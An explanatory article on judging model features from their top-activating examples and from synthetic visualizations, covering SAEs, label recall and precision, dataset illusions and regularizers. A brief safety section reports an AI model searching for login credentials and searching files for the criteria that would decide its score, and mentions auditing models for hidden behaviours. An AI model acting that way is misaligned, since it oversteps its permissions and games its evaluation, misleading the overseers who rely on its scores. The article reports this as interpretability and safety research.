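# How much maximally activating examples tell people about a model feature

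## How a model feature gets its description

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that pass between the layers come with no description of what they represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these numbers and the computations that produce them. One of its simplest and most common methods is to pick one internal quantity, collect the inputs that give it the highest values, and briefly describe what those inputs have in common. Other people can then rely on this description as a label without going back to the examples.

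*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) describes a well-known example from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized language model from Anthropic. The catalogue entry for feature 34M/31164353 showed some of the twenty passages on which the feature's value was highest, with colour marking the words where it was strongest. One passage mentioned a local park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in another some travellers hoped to see the bridge before sunset. The researchers labelled the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

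### The basic terms

A unit is a single neuron or channel of a neural network, and it outputs a number for each input. In an image network, a channel is one neuron repeated at every position of the picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

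Because of units like that one, researchers often study directions instead, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. The word "feature" can mean any internal quantity someone is trying to interpret, whether a unit or a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a structure in the network's activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, researchers must do causal experiments before they can call something a feature. The broader usage leaves open what the quantity means and whether it means anything.

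A feature's activation is its value on a given input. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has an activation at each token. The activation distribution is the spread of these values over a whole dataset. Most text has nothing to do with the bridge, so nearly all of the bridge feature's activations are zero, and the rest range from weak to strong. The top-activating examples are the inputs with the highest activations, such as the twenty passages above. Researchers can also create a feature visualization, which is a synthetic image optimized to make a feature's activation as high as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step.

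The bridge feature is a direction, and Templeton and colleagues found it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If x is the list of numbers inside the model at one token, the activation of feature i is, up to a scaling factor,

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

where w_i and b_i are learned weights and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The SAE multiplies each active feature by a direction of its own and adds up the results to get back something close to x. Training penalizes the error in this reconstruction and also the total amount of feature activity, which keeps most features at zero most of the time. The largest SAE in the 2024 study had about 33.5 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Averaged over the whole set,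 then, a feature was active on less than one token in 110,000.

### From examples to a label

Labeling a feature of a trained model takes five steps, each with its own assumption. First, the researcher runs a dataset through the model and records the feature's activation on every input. This assumes that the dataset contains the kinds of input the feature responds to. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features, has a page for feature 7516 in layer 6 of GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI language model. The page draws on 12,288 passages of web text with 128 tokens each, or about 1.6 million tokens. A feature as rare as the average one in Anthropic's largest SAE would be active on about fourteen of those tokens.

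Researchers then rank the examples by activation, which makes sense if a higher activation means a better example of whatever the feature represents. Templeton and colleagues consider this possibility for the bridge feature, but they also suggest that activation strength might track the model's confidence that a concept is present, and that some weak activations may come from flaws in the SAE or interference between overlapping features.

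The researcher looks at the top few inputs and treats them as representative of the rest. *Feature Visualization* describes real datasets as having an advantage over synthetic images because people can inspect inputs across the whole range of activations, including those that activate a feature only weakly. Showing only the top twenty inputs loses that advantage. The entry for the bridge feature did link to a larger random sample, but readers see it only if they follow the link.

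Finding what the examples share depends on human judgement, and it assumes that people will notice the common trait and have words for it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpreters bring their prior beliefs to the examples, while the model may be using concepts unfamiliar to them. Olah and colleagues encountered a mild case in InceptionV1, where they found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. These units seem to help locate the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The pattern is simple in retrospect, but the team had not anticipated it and found the units confusing at first.

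Last, the researcher generalizes by writing a label that also covers inputs outside the twenty. Templeton and colleagues ran a small check on this step. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every one. Sharkey and colleagues regard a label without this sort of check as a hypothesis, and they complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

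A language model can do the last two steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo did them for the GPT2-Small feature and wrote "information related to news articles, product features, and specifications". This description is broad enough to fit much ordinary web text, and it is hard to say what observation would count against it.

### Four readings of the same label

Someone who sees the label "Golden Gate Bridge" beside a feature may take it to mean that the passages that activate the feature most strongly all mention the bridge. Anyone can confirm this by reading those passages, but it could be true almost regardless of how the feature behaves on the rest of the dataset.

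The label can also be read more ambitiously, as a description of when the feature fires at all. Checking that reading requires looking at the whole activation distribution. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activations of the feature on a scale from 0, where the label was irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it fitted cleanly. The strong activations matched the label, while weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. These grades are evidence about the description's recall, which is the share of inputs activating the feature that the description fits. Its precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. The team found precision harder to measure, because nobody has an unbiased supply of text about a given concept and because a feature may represent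 something narrower than its label.

A label can match every input that activates a feature and still name the wrong cause, because properties of inputs tend to occur together. *Feature Visualization* describes an InceptionV1 unit whose synthetic image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges. A viewer would guess that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthetic images included some without eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. One of the real photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Someone using the label "dog head" to predict the unit's response would do well on pictures of dogs but would miss the spoon.

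Researchers can distinguish between candidate descriptions of a feature by changing one property of the input at a time. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so "typo in Python" was wrong. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typo" was wrong too. Because it also fired on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling, the team settled on a broader description that covered many kinds of errors in code.

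None of these tests show what the model uses the feature for. The researchers made this point about their own code-error feature, then clamped it, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. With the feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. With the feature at a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have had without it. In this case, the label describing what activates the feature also matched the feature's effect on the model's behaviour.

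A feature's label does not always predict what happens when the feature is amplified. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where an earlier version of the model was searching for login credentials. Most people would expect from the label that this would produce more of the same behaviour. Strong amplification instead suppressed the search, often because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Turning the feature down also suppressed the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying a negative connotation along with the idea of the risky action. The label accurately describes the text on which the feature fires but omits this connotation.

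Supporting all four readings for a single feature takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, units that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation, including top-activating photographs and feature visualizations. They also drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until the activation faded, traced the connections into and out of the units, and built a working copy by setting weights by hand. They still acknowledged that a rare second kind of input might activate the units.

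### Prediction as the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged explanations of models largely by "you'll know it when you see it". In the least demanding experiment they proposed instead, people see two explanations and choose the one they find better, which measures how convincing an explanation looks.

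In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it, the person also receives the model's output and must say how to change the input to get a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reverses this task by having people predict the model's behaviour on an input that has already been edited, since this is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits.

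Both tests can be applied to features by having people predict the activation instead of the model's output. In forward simulation, people see the top-activating examples or the label and predict whether a new input will activate the feature. In counterfactual simulation, they might predict what happens to the code-error feature when somebody corrects "rihgt" to "right". People can also predict what the model will write when somebody clamps the feature, which is relevant to what the model uses the feature for.

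Prediction is a fair test of a label because people want labels mainly for inputs that nobody has examined. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. A wrong label leads to wrong predictions, and a label vague enough to fit everything leads to predictions no better than those made without one. A person's impression that the examples have something in common doesn't reveal either problem.

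The score still needs a baseline, because people may predict well from general knowledge without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applies counterfactual simulation to question-answering models, therefore has the predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it, and counts only the improvement toward the explanation's score. For rare features, a useful test also has to include enough inputs on which the feature fires. Otherwise a person could score well by always answering "inactive", which would be right on more than 99.99 percent of tokens for the average feature in Anthropic's largest SAE.

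A low score is also ambiguous, because the person may have been given a false label or may have misunderstood a true one. According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), simulation tasks test two properties together: faithfulness (whether the explanation matches what the model does) and intelligibility (whether people can follow it).

### Where people use these labels now

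Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other directions, including sets from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba. Its guide *SAE Features* explains that a language model wrote the labels for many features after seeing their top activations. Visitors can vote on a label, add their own, or enter text to see whether the feature fires.

Labels are also used in safety work. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts on which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its score. The system card shows that feature's top-activating examples next to the transcript, and staff reviewed the most concerning groups of transcripts by hand. *AuditBench* (2026) tests methods for uncovering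 hidden behaviours in models, with an AI agent as the auditor. One of the agent's tools returns features active on 50 prompts with their written explanations, so a bad label can mislead the agent.

Some newer methods try to avoid labeling features from examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that SAE output needs interpretation and presents a tool that translates activations into text. Other methods keep the labels but check them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats automatic feature names as hypotheses and tests them with held-out examples, altered prompts and causal interventions.

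## What the strongest examples leave undetermined

A feature's top-activating examples show where its activation peaks but don't determine its activation on other inputs. If the weakest of the top 20 examples has an activation of 8, a researcher knows the activations of those 20 and that no other input in the dataset activates the feature above 8. The remaining inputs could have any activations between 0 and 8, in any arrangement, without changing the top 20. On inputs outside the dataset, the activation could also exceed 8.

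People who label a feature from its strongest examples assume that similar inputs activate it and other inputs don't. This assumption can fail because the feature activates weakly on something else, the examples share more than one property, the dataset is unusual, or some similar inputs don't activate the feature.

### A worked example

Imagine a feature that fires on 1,000 of the 100,000 snippets in a text corpus. Its top 20 snippets all come from contracts, so a researcher labels it "contracts". A full count would look like this:

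| | Contract | Not a contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 3,680 | 95,320 | 99,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The label fits 100 percent of the top 20. Its recall, the share of activating snippets that it fits, is 320/1,000, or 32 percent. Its precision, the share of contract snippets that activate the feature, is 320/4,000, or 8 percent. In general, if A is the set of inputs that activate a feature and D is the set of inputs that fit its description,

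recall = |A ∩ D| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ D| / |D|

where the bars count the members of a set. Nobody could work out either number from the top 20, which contain no contract that leaves the feature inactive and none of the 680 other snippets that activate it.

The label carries some information, since a contract is about eleven times as likely as any other snippet to activate the feature. But using the label to predict activations would produce 4,360 mistakes on this corpus, compared with 1,000 from always predicting "inactive".

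Some researchers name these quantities differently because they think of the feature as a detector for a concept. Turner, Jermyn and Batson's *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (July 2024) defines specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present when the feature fires, which is the description's recall. It defines sensitivity as the likelihood that the feature fires when the concept is present, which is the description's precision.

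Real labels can also score poorly on both measures. Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had explanation scores of at least 0.8, meaning that GPT-4 could predict activations well from the label. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label and placed them in sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label fitted. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

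These labels could score well because GPT-4 had predicted activations on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If 1 percent of excerpts mention 2001, the five random ones have only about a 5 percent chance of exposing the mistake.

A label can also have good recall and poor precision. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" still gets a high explanation score, because it fits all the cases where the feature fires. According to the paper, this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

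### Weaker activations

In the contract example, every snippet that doesn't fit the label ranks below the top 20. Templeton and colleagues found a milder version of this in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus grade how well text matched the labels of four features, which covered the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. For all four, it judged the text behind strong activations to be highly consistent with the label, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. The transit feature fired strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly on text such as assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Tunnels and through-holes are recognizably related, but few people would predict the connection from the label.

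The team chose these four features because they had straightforward interpretations, so the results don't show how a typical feature behaves. The results also have several possible explanations. For example, a feature may respond weakly to ideas related to its main concept, or its label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. In the second case the researcher should rewrite the label, but they can't tell the two cases apart from the grades alone.

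*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a similar decline is common in models that sort news articles by topic. One feature's highest activations concerned nuclear weapons, while lower ones concerned international conflict more broadly. Another feature fired most strongly on the Space Shuttle. At lower activations, it fired on "shuttle" in a context unrelated to space and on "enterprise" in a reference to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shared its name with one of the shuttles.

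Weak activations can also represent a different concept from strong ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) plots the activations of neurons in a Llama language model separately for each topic in a collection of news articles. For the neurons most relevant to a topic, the activations formed bell-shaped distributions with different averages and limited overlap, so each topic tended to fall in a different part of a neuron's range. The distributions overlapped more for less relevant neurons. If a neuron works this way, its top examples show only the concept at the upper end of its range.

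Many studies with human raters would have missed all of this. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that earlier crowdsourced evaluations showed raters a neuron's most highly activating inputs and asked how well a description matched them. Those raters would have given the description "contracts" the highest score.

### Properties that occur together

Contracts share many properties, including numbered clauses, named parties and the word "shall". The imaginary feature might respond to "shall" and have contracts at the top because they use the word so often. The 680 other snippets could then be statutes, technical standards and Bible verses, and the 3,680 inactive contract snippets could be passages without the word. This explanation fits the top 20 examples as well as the explanation that the feature responds to contracts.

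Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found SAE features for Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, that fired on text their labels didn't cover. A language model had labelled one feature "references to coffee". In ordinary text the letters "coff" nearly always belong to "coffee", but the feature also fired on "coffin". A feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" fired more generally on words containing "mor". A third, with a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on the exposure setting of a camera.

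They then tested the coffee feature's effect on the model's output. They gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally continued with text about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Anyone who relied on the label "coffee" would find this surprising, but it fits a feature for the letters "coff".

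Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and present them as a warning, so the examples don't show how often labels fail in this way. They also found features that matched their labels well. One was another coffee feature, in an earlier layer, which fired on "espresso" and on coffee-related text in German and Japanese.

When two properties almost always occur together in a dataset, collecting more top examples from it won't show which one the feature responds to. Finding out requires controlled changes to the input, like those that researchers used to narrow down the label of the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

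### Dependence on the dataset

The top examples are the strongest inputs in one particular collection, and a different collection can suggest a different label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the model's final layer and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They used four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total:

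| Dataset | Contents | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | A random subset of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Toronto BookCorpus | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The top QNLI sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took objects out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and a plausible label.

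To find out whether this was typical, the team built an interface that showed people ten sentences at a time. These were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how the team had selected them. They recorded whether the sentences shared a pattern and marked the ones that showed it. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a structural property such as length. Two people annotated each set.

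Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets for neurons (80 percent) and 27 of the 33 for random directions (82 percent), but in only 4 of the 29 random sets of sentences (14 percent). The patterns in the top-activating sets were therefore mostly real properties of the sentences. But they often changed with the dataset, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

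People found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons, even though nothing about the model singles out a random direction as meaningful. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature to represent that pattern.

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that the datasets cover different, narrow parts of the language. A simple linear classifier identified which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region of the space in each dataset.

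This explains why the patterns differ but not why they exist. The second proposed cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences for a direction may come from one small cluster and so share a topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction. The team compared the distances among top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one.

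The third cause is that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons, and the 1 percent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the team removed these outlying sentences.

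BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of neurons and words. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers therefore advise testing any interpretation on several datasets, because a pattern that holds across them is more likely to come from the model than from one collection of text.

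The study annotated a small number of neurons in one layer of an old model, and its percentages may not apply to SAE features. The advice still applies to current catalogues, because a label written from one sample of web text has the same weakness until someone tests it on other text.

### Similar inputs that leave the feature inactive

Top examples are all inputs on which the feature fires, so they can't show where it fails to fire. Turner and colleagues looked for such failures in the four Claude 3 Sonnet features whose weaker activations Claude 3 Opus had graded. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each feature's concept and kept those with high ratings. Too few of these were about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they examined only the other three features.

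All three features were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature didn't fire anywhere in a passage about molecules that inhibit the growth of nerve fibres, and the tourist attractions feature didn't fire on a description of Angkor Wat. The researchers found other features that fired in some of the places these missed, including one that fired very close to the word "brain". Several features may therefore each cover part of a broad concept, with each label describing more than its feature responds to.

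This method can't distinguish a feature that fails to respond to its own concept from a label that is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it: the ten strongest and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new texts that kept whatever the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. One feature fired on the word "resource" in programming discussions. Its excerpts included a question about JavaScript's resource folder, and the new texts included one about configuring a resource directory in a Python program. The feature's sensitivity is the share of about ten new texts that activate it.

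Most features did well. In SAEs with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B language model, average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87. In SAEs with about 65,000 features, it was between 0.92 and 0.94. So top examples are a fairly good guide to whether a feature will activate on very similar text. This is compatible with the failures that Turner and colleagues found, because text modelled closely on fifteen excerpts is a much easier test than arbitrary text on the same broad subject.

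Some features that looked easy to interpret were exceptions. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 1,347 features had explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 had zero sensitivity, meaning that none of the new texts activated them. Tian and colleagues suspect a flaw in the test for only three of the eight, where the new texts opened with the words meant to activate the feature and so gave it no earlier context.

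To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the team mixed 62 that had failed to activate their features with real activating excerpts and unrelated texts. Raters who didn't know which was which called 79 percent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 percent of the real excerpts. They called only one failed text "unrelated". A feature may depend on a condition that people can't see in fifteen excerpts, or it may be unreliable. Either way, someone who had studied the examples would wrongly predict that the feature would fire on these texts.

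The averages cover a favourable selection of features. The researchers excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens, and any feature that was inactive on more than a tenth of its excerpts after they shortened those excerpts. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the million-feature SAE passed both filters. In a separate group of 112 smaller SAEs, the second filter alone raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

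Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, identified one way a feature can drop out in SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero. When they paraphrased a text, features whose scores had been closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it. A small change in wording was enough for a competing feature to displace one near the cutoff. A feature usually scores far above the cutoff on its top examples, so those examples are the least likely to show this instability.

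In one team's GPT-2 experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), raising k, the number of features kept active, from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of less common features by about 15 percentage points. Changing the total number of features made little difference. Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with lower sensitivity in larger SAEs and higher sensitivity in those that kept more features active. The two teams used different models, features and test texts, so it remains unclear which SAE designs make features more reliable.

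### Why the strongest examples may still matter most

Templeton and colleagues defend focusing on strong activations by arguing that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. In an SAE's reconstruction, an activation of 10 contributes ten times as much as an activation of 1. If weak activations hardly affect the output, a label that fits only the strong ones may be enough to explain what the model does.

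The team found that rounding small activations down to zero could make features more specific without greatly increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. This supports their argument, although a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the output. Amplifying features also produced results that matched their labels. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum, and it advised walking across a bridge to reach a nearby grocery store when the transit feature was set to five times its maximum. These amplification experiments tested features above their normal range, so they provide little evidence about weak activations.

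Weak activations can also matter because there are many of them. Suppose the 20 strongest snippets in the contract example have an average activation of 10 and the other 980 have an average of 1. The top 20 then supply 200 units of activation and the rest supply 980, so over 80 percent of the feature's total activation comes from snippets the researcher never saw. A direct test of their effect would remove only the weak activations, then only the strong ones, and compare how much the model's output changes each time.

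SAE features may also be cleaner than neurons, which would make their top examples more representative. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus also wrote descriptions of 100 features and 100 neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. Random features also received higher specificity grades than neurons. This evidence is stronger than the four chosen examples because the team selected the features at random, but it shows only that features are better than neurons on average.

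Sparsity also makes it easier to sample the inputs a feature responds to. The BERT neurons had some value on every sentence, so there was no natural boundary between responding and not responding, whereas an SAE feature is nonzero on only a small set of inputs. In the contract example, five randomly chosen activating snippets would all be contracts only about once in 300 attempts, so even a sample that small would probably expose the poor recall. Checking precision requires sampling from contracts instead, and only about four in a random sample of 50 would activate the feature.

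## How synthetic visualizations are made and when they mislead

To find what activates a feature, a researcher can construct an input instead of searching a dataset. The standard method is activation maximization, which changes an input in small steps to increase the feature's activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They had also considered collecting each unit's top-activating examples, but that would have required deciding how many to keep and working out what they had in common.

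### The algorithm

For an image network, the procedure is:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the feature's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, which gives the effect of making each pixel slightly brighter.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

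The network's weights stay fixed, so only the image changes. If the gradient at one pixel is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by about 0.003. Each step makes thousands of these changes at once.

Most later versions maximize the activation minus a penalty:

x* = argmax_x [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and s(x) is the feature's activation on it. The regularizer R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural in some respect, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. x* is the image with the highest score, s(x) − λR(x). If λ is 0.1, an image with an activation of 12 and a penalty of 50 scores 7, while an image with an activation of 10 and a penalty of 5 scores 9.5.

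Erhan and colleagues used a fixed limit instead of a penalty. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its norm, a measure of the overall size of its pixel values, matched the average in the dataset. Without such a limit, the activation could rise just because the pixel values got larger.

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" tested activation maximization on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. It ran the method from nine random starting images for each unit, and most runs ended with roughly the same pattern and a similar activation. This was surprising because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. The paper suggests that each unit might have one dominant peak, in which case an image of that peak would describe the unit well. Polysemantic units in later networks don't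 fit this explanation.

### Why plain optimization produces noise

For larger image classifiers, the algorithm without a regularizer produces an image full of fine, meaningless-looking patterns that activate the unit very strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The algorithm can separately adjust each of the about 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and many changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large activation.

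The structure of the networks seems to contribute. Many of them shrink the image between layers, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient passes back through these steps, it picks up a checkerboard pattern, which the algorithm then adds to the image. The article presents this as an important but partial explanation.

Frequency penalties, one of several remedies researchers have tried, discourage fine detail. One such penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and uses the sum as R(x). Slightly blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both reduce noise, but they also discourage real edges, so a unit that responds to thin stripes could end up with a misleadingly smooth picture.

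Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each optimization step, and researchers often rotate and rescale it slightly as well. These changes favor patterns that still activate the unit after small movements, such as a curve or an eye, over noise that depends on the exact position of every pixel.

One run still gives only one image, even for a unit that responds to several things. Optimizing several images together, with a diversity term that penalizes similarity between them, helps show more of those things. For one InceptionV1 unit, this produced several types of ball. But the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, and *Feature Visualization* mentions eyes that appeared for this reason.

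A learned image prior replaces these simple rules with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used an image generator as the prior in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, and their images looked almost real. But a viewer can't tell which details the unit responds to and which the generator supplied.

The method in *Feature Visualization* (2017) combined random transformations with a different way of representing the image, as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. It scaled the waves so that fine patterns changed more slowly than coarse ones, though fine patterns could still form if the gradient consistently pointed toward them. Each image took 2,560 steps. At every step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it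 again.

Researchers still use similar methods. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes SAE features in image models by starting from noise, penalizing total variation and large pixel values, and applying random transformations at each step.

### MACO and deeper networks

The 2017 recipe worked poorly on newer and deeper classifiers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used the recipe to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and compared them with photographs. The synthetic images contained far more fine detail than the photographs. Older networks such as VGG didn't have this problem.

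Their method, MACO, prevents this with a fixed constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ s( τ( F⁻¹( r·e^(iφ) ) ) ) ]

The list r contains the fixed magnitudes and φ contains the phases. F⁻¹ converts the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E_τ is the average over these transformations. The team fixed the magnitudes because earlier experiments had shown that people recognize objects mainly from phase. MACO needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise, and has no λ to tune.

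To compare MACO with the 2017 recipe, Fel and colleagues made 500 images for each of three classifiers, each image maximizing the score for one class. They then tested how often six other classifiers identified the intended class. For images made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the rate was 64 to 96 percent with MACO and 25 to 61 percent with the 2017 recipe. MACO images were also closer to real photographs of the class on two measures of similarity. In a test with human participants, MACO images were more helpful than the older ones for predicting which picture would activate a unit most strongly.

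The more natural images activated the class units less strongly. With its usual transformations, MACO reached an average class score of 5.1 on FlexiViT. Without cropping, noise and the transparency mask, it reached 11.7, but its images were further from real photographs.

### What the image shows and what the regularizer adds

The original argument for synthesis, made for images in *Feature Visualization*, was that it separates the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany the cause. If only "shall" raises the activation of the imaginary contracts feature, an optimizer would add that word without the named parties or numbered clauses. Later researchers tested whether the pictures help people identify causes.

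The argument works best when the optimizer can change anything, but that freedom also produces noise. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum with unregularized images at one end and dataset examples at the other. Strong regularization gives more realistic images, but it can bring back the misleading correlations that synthesis was supposed to remove. A generator trained on photographs in which dogs have eyes may add eyes to an image for a unit that responds only to fur.

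An essay on the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, also titled *Feature Visualization*, raises a related objection, that researchers developed these methods by keeping the changes that made the images easier to understand and dropping others. If researchers adjust a method until its output looks meaningful, that output is poor evidence that the network's units represent things people can understand. The essay compares this with running many statistical analyses and reporting the one that worked. It still describes the images as useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways.

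The essay also questions whether the fine patterns are just noise. Regularizers remove them because people can't interpret them, but nobody had conclusively shown that natural images lack such patterns or that classifiers don't use them. If a classifier does use them, the regularizer removes part of what the visualization is meant to show. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of MACO, since showing what a model relies on may sometimes require images that don't have the frequencies of a natural photograph.

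These objections apply more strongly to some regularizers than to others. A learned generator can add an eye to a patch of fur, but MACO's fixed magnitudes can't, because they contain no information about particular objects. The viewer should therefore know which regularizer produced an image. A detail that appears under several regularizers is better evidence than a detail that appears under only one.

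### Comparing synthetic and natural images inside a network

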